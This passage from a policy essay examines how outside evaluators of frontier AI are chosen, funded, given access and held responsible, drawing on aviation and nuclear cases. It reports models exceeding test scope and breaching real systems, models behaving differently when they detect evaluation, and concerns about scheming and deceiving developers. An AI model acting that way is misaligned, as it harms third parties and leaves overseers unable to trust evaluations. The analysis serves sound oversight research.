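The accord also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, made this criticism in Fortune (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*) and gave the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then evaluates them. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so Desai would benefit from stricter qualifications. The criticism is still right, because two companies could both keep their promise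 with audits of very different quality.

### The evaluators' own conditions

Some evaluators have tried to fill this gap themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions for outsiders who work inside a developer. It came out on 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its contract with Accenture. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

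The letter asks for the following:

- **Independence.** Developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and payment should not depend on the findings. The evaluator should have full editorial control.
- **Several evaluators.** Each developer should admit more than one organisation and let them disclose where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
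- **Transparency.** Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, evidence and terms of access, and speak directly to the board. Developers may redact only to protect critical interests, and within a time limit.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need protection from vindictive lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.
- **Access.** Evaluators should see what the developer's own highly privileged employees can see, apart from customers' sensitive data, and talk to staff one to one.

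Accenture would probably fail the first condition because it sells services based on Claude. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closer, but the letter allows developers to protect intellectual property, so it might not have prevented the redactions in METR's November assessment. Many signatories run or work for evaluation organisations and would gain from more demand for their services, so the conditions need careful examination. Most of the conditions would also make evaluations harder to influence, however.

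The letter describes AEF-1, a standard that sets terms for outside evaluations, as one way to make such conditions routine. It lists METR's May 2026 report on four developers as an early adoption of the standard. METR let companies drop out of that report without any announcement, so early adoption did not guarantee that the public would learn about every evaluation. AEF-1 is voluntary, and a developer that dislikes its terms can look for an evaluator that does not insist on them.

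### Who answers for a wrong evaluation?

| | Legally binding | Outside check | Who chooses the evaluator | Access | Who can face a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Yes | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | Developer | Whatever the audit reasonably needs | Developer |
| California and New York laws | Yes | None required | – | – | Developer |
| EU AI Act | Yes | When the Commission decides to evaluate | Commission | Programming interface or source code | Developer |
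| EU Code of Practice | No | External evaluation, with exceptions | Developer | "Appropriate" | Nobody under the code itself |
| White House accord | No | External auditor or evaluator | Developer | Not specified | Nobody |
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | No | Several embedded evaluators | Developer | Like that of highly privileged employees | Nobody |

None of these rules penalizes an evaluator for reaching a wrong conclusion. Illinois comes closest by requiring the lead auditor to sign the report and certify its results. The Illinois act also leaves other legal duties in place, so a developer could sue a careless auditor under their contract, though someone harmed by a model would probably find it much harder to sue. In nuclear power, by contrast, the NRC can act against a contractor that knowingly gives it false information.

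Evaluators have already made serious mistakes. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached another company's systems during a safety test. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model had gained internet access because an outside firm, Irregular, had misconfigured the test. Holding Meta responsible for the breach is reasonable, since it owned the model and hired the firm. But if evaluators are never held responsible for anything, the careful ones have to compete with firms that charge less because they do less work.

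Too much liability would deter small non-profits from auditing AI companies, because they could not risk a lawsuit from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow established good practice. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of US listed companies. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Losing accreditation would threaten a firm's whole business, so this power might deter careless work better than a fine, if the body were willing to use it.

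The US may choose a weaker arrangement. The Director of National Intelligence, who leads the White House task force on the accord, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Developers know the technology best, but a body they control would have little reason to accredit auditors they find difficult.

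### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit also need to know how much the auditor could check. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the developer is.

At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides and can mainly describe a particular system. The best existing practice in January 2026 was AAL-1. The proposal recommends that level as the starting point for frontier AI generally and wants the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-2, the auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole organisation. METR's later work inside Anthropic, which used internal data and staff interviews, was probably a step towards AAL-2, although it concentrated on one type of risk.

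AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the highest level, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. That standard is demanding because inspectors can be deceived even when their instruments are genuine, as government inspectors were during the gas-tight test at Fukushima Daiichi, when workers pumped in air.

Labelling audits this way would make it harder for a developer to present a brief test as a full investigation. Someone would have to check the labels, though, because a developer and its auditor would both like to claim a higher level. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors who lack some of the expertise could subcontract parts of the work. That is sensible for a specialised subject such as biological weapons, but it would introduce the layers of subcontracting that caused problems at Olkiluoto.

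### Pooled funding

The simplest way to weaken a developer's hold over its evaluator is to have someone else pay the evaluator. Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund that would choose and pay evaluators, so an evaluator that criticised one company would not lose its income. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Anthropic has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture directly.

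If the developers controlled the fund, they could still favour lenient evaluators, and if contributions were voluntary, a company could stop paying after a bad report. A compulsory levy run by an independent body would avoid both problems. The Illinois act already makes large developers share the state's costs of administering the law. The state could extend that fee to cover audits and appoint the auditors itself.

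Pooled funding would not give evaluators a right of access. METR takes no money from developers but still depends on their invitations, so a fund would work best alongside a law requiring developers to grant access.

### Public or private evaluators

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, commercial and non-profit, partly because governments may lack the expertise and speed to do everything themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), by Merlin Stein and colleagues, compares auditing in nine regulated industries and reaches a different conclusion about the most critical tests.

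They first consider the scale of the risk. The case for having a public body do the check is stronger if a failure could harm large numbers of people who have no say in the contract. They then consider how sensitive the information is, since a government can hold secrets, including about weapons, that it would not want to share with a private firm. Finally, they consider how hard it is to verify a developer's claims. If outsiders cannot easily tell a good evaluation from a bad one, competition between private evaluators will not reliably reward the good ones.

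Advanced AI scores high on all three, so they recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Under public supervision, private firms could do the more familiar work, such as governance and security audits and tests that don't need such access. The public bodies might need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU. This division is sensible, but it depends on governments hiring those people, and the FAA never had enough engineers to match Boeing's.

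The US government has increased its testing, signing agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). But public evaluators are not necessarily independent or open. PBS News reported in November that officials at the federal testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*AP sources*, 2026). The White House also had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models before their release (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

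A public evaluator doesn't depend on developers for business, but its staff may worry about displeasing the president. Having both public and private evaluators examine the most dangerous models would make it harder for a company or a government to suppress a finding. Governments seem to want private evaluators as well. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of AI. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU.

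### The developers' position and the security objection

Developers accept outside assessment but have wanted to decide when it is needed. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes a process in which internal teams assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, and outsiders can support both stages "where appropriate". Outsiders might confirm a result, contribute an independent method or supply missing expertise. This avoids paying them to repeat routine tests, but a developer that has overlooked a danger may not see the need for outside assessment. By September 2026, several company leaders had gone further by calling for embedded evaluators, as the AI Evaluator Forum acknowledged.

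Wider access carries security risks. Every extra person who can reach a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is someone a thief could bribe or hack. Evaluators may also learn the secrets of several competitors, or details that would help an attacker get around a model's safeguards.

But evaluators rarely need to take such material away, because they can work on the developer's premises and computers, as Illinois allows. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of the team, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. The summary is the weaker option, because the auditor would have to trust a system that the developer might control. A ban on taking notes makes it harder to check the auditor's reasoning later.

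Restricting access also creates safety risks. An evaluator with too little access may miss a dangerous ability, or overstate the danger because it cannot see the safeguards in place. Developers have good reason to control how evaluators handle secrets, but these risks weaken the case for withholding relevant evidence altogether.

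## What made delegated safety work reliable, and whether AI evaluation has it

Each accident had several causes, and nobody can rerun it with one of them removed. But in some cases, two companies did the same job differently, or inspectors caught the faults in one part and missed those in another. These contrasts are the best evidence of what keeps delegated safety work reliable.

Alaska Airlines and ValuJet both had mechanics remove old oxygen generators, but only Alaska's instructions required them to discharge every one. Workers need full information about a job, including its dangers. At Olkiluoto in Finland, TVO and the regulator found faults in the steel liner at the factory, where their own inspectors could see it. They learned months late that workers had changed the concrete mixture, because they were relying on the companies in between. Japan's regulator made little progress investigating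 TEPCO's cracks until it had GE's copies of the reports. In both countries, officials found problems sooner when they could examine the original work or data.

An extra signature helped much less. Air Midwest required a second person to inspect the cable adjustment, but the inspector had already helped decide which steps to skip. A checker has to be separate from both the people who do the work and the people who need it finished by a certain date. Even a good checker needs somewhere to report findings. GE's inspectors recorded the cracks, but TEPCO had the records deleted, and Boeing's unit members had no easy way to reach the FAA once colleagues had dismissed their doubts about MCAS.

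The Nimrod project team could not judge the safety case it had bought, and the FAA had similar trouble judging the analyses it delegated to Boeing. Regulators also struggled to oversee contractors. The FAA's inspector did not know that SMART's mechanics were working at Huntington, and Japanese law gave the government little power over Hitachi after the rigged leak test.

Two further conditions each rest on a single case. The first is that an outside body can hold the operator responsible for its contractors' work. Only the Nimrod's operator regulated itself, so no outside body could do this. ValuJet, Air Midwest, TEPCO and TVO were all legally responsible for their contractors' work, and it still went wrong. Enforceable responsibility is still worth having, because without it nobody can make an operator meet the other conditions. The second is a short chain of contracts. Investigators blamed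 the length of the chain only at Olkiluoto, and at Huntington two tiers were enough to cause confusion.

| Condition | Where its absence did harm | Where it is present | AI evaluation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable responsibility at the operator (one case) | Nimrod | US airline rules; Appendix B | Partial: some laws carry fines, but the White House accord has no penalty |
| Operator able to judge the work | Nimrod | UK nuclear site licences | Fairly good: developers have the experts, but Anthropic and Meta missed badly configured tests |
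| Full information for the contractor | ValuJet; Olkiluoto 3 | FAA's 2015 contract maintenance rule | Varies with each contract |
| Checker separate from the doer and the schedule | Air Midwest; 737 MAX | Required inspections at US airlines | Partial: METR takes no money from developers, but Anthropic pays Accenture |
| Findings the client cannot block | TEPCO; 737 MAX | Part 21 defect reports | Weak: developers can redact, though some evaluators may disclose that they did |
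| Regulator able to inspect the contractor | Air Midwest; Hitachi's work for TEPCO | FAA-certified repair stations | Largely missing: the laws concentrate on developers |
| Few tiers (one case) | Olkiluoto 3 | French limit of three tiers | Mostly met: developers usually hire or invite evaluators directly |
| Re-checking of raw evidence | TEPCO; Korean cables; Nimrod | New tests of the Korean cables | Partial: some evaluators see internal data, but the public rarely does |

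### What OpenAI's evaluators may see and say

OpenAI's recent contracts show that outside evaluation still depends heavily on the developer. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers the same access as employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations on 16 November. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce investigate whether models behave dangerously, and Goodfire studies models' inner workings. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners without being forced to.

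The pilot does give the evaluators much more than a finished model to test. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. METR can sample versions of the model saved during the run and set its own priorities within the agreed limits. This access matters because some dangers appear before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI system broke into another company's systems during testing. A test of the final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

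The limits are mostly on scope and time. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. By contrast, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A short pilot is a reasonable way to start, but the evaluator cannot see what the company does after the pilot ends.

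Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. But if an employee says that the company skipped a test and there is no document to prove it, OpenAI can keep that claim out of the report by declining to confirm it. The request for confirmation might also help managers work out who had talked.

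This restriction is serious if Maurice Chiodo is right about what auditors need. Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need access to people, and that giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none. ValuJet's auditors would have learned more about the oxygen generators from the mechanics than from SabreTech's certificates.

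OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible if publishing the finding would help an attacker. Nuclear suppliers also get time to evaluate a defect, but must notify the regulator promptly if it could create a substantial hazard. AI evaluators could similarly tell a public authority at once and the public later. GovAI recommends clear routes for escalating urgent findings, which would allow this if one led outside the company.

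Working inside a developer may also make an evaluator too friendly to criticise it. Chiodo worries about auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays, and the law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The risk is real, but the older cases suggest that pay and authority matter more than where an evaluator is based. TVO's inspectors went to the liner factory regularly and still reported its mistakes. Boeing's unit members found this harder because the company controlled their careers. OpenAI's rules for the pilot cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which should help if they stop evaluators from judging a company they hope to work for.

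Goodfire, by contrast, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thought looked a lot like contract work. The work may make the models safer, but a firm that helps fix a model should not also declare it safe.

Evaluators, including public ones, also need supervision. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. It published a report on the incident and has since changed the practice. The FAA inspects repair stations and might find an unsafe procedure before it hurts anyone,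 but frontier AI evaluators mostly have to find such problems themselves.

### When two checks miss the same thing

QinetiQ's check of the Nimrod's safety case added almost nothing, because its staff had not read the reports. Nuclear engineers developed a simple way to show why a second safeguard can add so little when they studied backup equipment. One maintenance mistake, for example, can disable both a pump and its backup. The engineer Karl Fleming proposed the beta-factor model for this problem in the 1970s, and US nuclear risk assessments now use more detailed models of the same kind.

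The model also works for inspections. Let p be the chance that one check misses a problem, and b the fraction of those misses that come from a cause both checks share. The chance that both miss it is then

bp + ((1 − b)p)²

The first term, bp, covers problems that get past both checks for the same reason. The second covers problems that both checks miss for unrelated reasons. With three checks, the square in the second term becomes a cube if the shared cause defeats all three. Suppose each check misses one problem in ten, so p = 0.1.

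| Shared fraction b | Two checks both miss | Three checks all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.81% | 1.07% |
| 0.5 | 5.25% | 5.01% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

If two checks each miss 10 percent of problems and share no causes of error, together they miss 1 percent. If they share half their causes of error, together they miss 5.25 percent, and adding a third check of the same kind hardly helps. Reducing the shared fraction from half to a tenth would help far more, even with only two checks.

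These numbers are illustrative. Nuclear analysts can estimate the shared fraction from records of equipment failures, but nobody has comparable records for AI evaluators. The model also assumes that every check is equally good and that a shared cause always defeats all of them. This is too simple for checks done by people, because a reviewer who reads a bad report may still notice that its argument makes no sense.

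In METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They criticised its reasoning, but would probably have missed any incident that Anthropic had overlooked. METR's November assessment had a better chance of catching such an omission because it drew on internal data and interviews. Transluce's pilot could also help if its staff read the transcripts behind OpenAI's tests as well as the scores.

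Checks that rely on the developer's own models probably share more weaknesses with the models being assessed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude of its main misalignment assessment. The review might catch errors in the argument, but Claude could have the same weaknesses as the models being assessed, so the review should not count as a separate check.

Anthropic also used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts in its wider search for cybersecurity incidents, after a first scan had flagged them for signs of internet access. The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring but weak evidence. A search that missed a third of incidents at random would still find all four about one time in five. If Claude had trouble recognising some kind of misbehaviour, the search could have missed every case of it.

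### No agreed limit to inspect against

AI evaluators have no agreed limit on the risk that a model will deceive its developer, whereas aircraft inspectors work to agreed limits. Cotra argues that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests for misaligned behaviour, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests without making them safer. She adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI.

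This makes the comparison with aviation and nuclear power weakest on whether a model is safe, which is the question people most want answered. It matters less for the eight conditions, because an evaluator can keep raw records or refuse a veto without an agreed danger limit. Appendix B has lasted since 1970 partly because it mostly governs how companies work and sets no limits for particular parts.

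One reply to Cotra is that aviation and nuclear power had no mature standards at first either, and inspectors helped to create them. This reply has some merit. The US adopted Appendix B only after incidents and near-misses at plants, and Japan inspected reactors for decades without a standard for how much cracking was acceptable. Cotra's own proposal is similar, since she wants investigators to produce and publish evidence that the industry can use to develop shared standards.

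But Japan's inspections also lacked a standard for judging cracks, which gave TEPCO's staff a reason to hide even harmless ones. An AI developer that finds an ambiguous sign of deception has a similar reason to keep quiet. Engineers also improved their rules after accidents that killed many people but left others able to learn from them. The AI industry can't count on learning that way if Cotra is right to worry about humanity losing control of AI.

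Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that creating auditing standards is "actively harmful" because it produces inconsistent rules that companies ignore and that soon go out of date. They propose a board that would keep revising the methods, and they want auditors to examine the whole development process as well as the product. The board is a good idea, but their objection to fixed standards goes too far. A rule that evaluators must see original data, for example, would not go out of date when a developer released a new model.

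### A model that can tell who is asking

A test of an AI model can mislead even if everyone involved is honest, whereas TEPCO's leak test misled because people rigged it. In August 2026 Transluce reported on an experiment in which researchers gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the person seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer ones no longer do, so the behaviour is harder to spot. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that its models may recognise that they are being tested more often than the company believes.

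This also raises the fraction of failures that share a cause in the beta-factor model. Five evaluators with different funders and different tests could all miss the same behaviour if the AI recognises each test as a test. Keeping the evaluators independent of the developer would not solve that.

Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that reading a random sample of interactions does not help anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right, and evaluators will probably need records of ordinary use as well as tests. Records of internal use, which Apollo plans to examine at OpenAI, are especially useful because a company can study them before it releases the model.

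### Findings that expire, and too few people to renew them

Standards for AI can go out of date as quickly as test results. Manheim and colleagues argue that a safety standard written for ChatGPT at its release would have been inadequate by the end of 2023, because in less than a year OpenAI replaced the model behind it and then added image input and image generation. New uses can also create risks without any change to the model. Early audits of text-only models did not test whether they could carry out long projects, because nobody had yet built the software needed to run them on such projects.

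The review that METR published on 5 November 2026 covered Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier, so it could not show whether the latest models were safe. Even quarterly reports would sometimes arrive too late, so evaluators also need to follow changes as they happen.

Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they do not understand. This may be too strict, since an intelligent customer in British nuclear power does not have to match its contractor's expertise. But even under the looser standard, it would be hard to find enough people to audit several large developers at once.

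The shortage also makes evaluators less independent of each other and of the companies. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect the assessment of both. Apollo has worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to prevent scheming, and will now judge whether OpenAI's training encourages similar behaviour. That experience will help Apollo ask better questions, but an evaluator who had not worked on the earlier project might criticise more freely.

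Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that the ability to check AI is not keeping up with what AI can do. He contrasts AI's mathematical results, which come with proofs that others can check, with its behaviour in safety tests. He proposes public, standardised testing tools, which would let a few evaluators do more. But if every evaluator used the same tools, they would all miss the same problems, so some should keep developing their own.

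### The contracts that never led to an inquiry

Most evidence about delegated safety work comes from failures. In many years, airlines have paid contractors for more than half of their maintenance, and almost none of that work led to an accident. No one holds an inquiry when maintenance goes well, so the weaknesses that investigators found after crashes may also be common at companies that have never had one.

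The inspector general's auditors found problems at most of the US repair stations they visited, which is some evidence that such problems are common. An investigator who finds out-of-date manuals after a crash should therefore not assume that they explain it.

The record also leaves out bad work that nobody discovered. Neither TEPCO's hidden cracks nor South Korea's forged cable tests caused an accident, and both might have stayed secret without a tip-off. Because accident records omit both successful work and failures that have not yet hurt anyone, they can make contracting out look either more dangerous or safer than it is.

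The case for giving contractors full information and re-checking raw evidence is stronger than the case for limiting tiers of subcontractors, because it relies less on counting disasters. Japan's regulator learned more from GE's copies than from TEPCO's, and that would be true even if most inspection reports in the industry were honest. The case for limiting tiers is weaker because many long chains of contracts may have worked well without attracting attention.

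AI evaluation has a similar gap in its records. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines public evidence of how companies respond to evaluations, but a company that quietly fixes or ignores a problem may leave none. Evaluators could reduce the gap by publishing a list of every assessment they start, including those that find nothing and those that a developer ends early.

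Evaluators could also measure how often they miss things. A developer can train a small model to misbehave in a known way, or hide examples of bad behaviour among ordinary transcripts, and see which evaluators find them. OpenAI and METR have already stress-tested some of OpenAI's monitoring systems. If several evaluators took the same test without comparing notes, the results would show how often they made the same mistakes, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour somebody had thought to plant.
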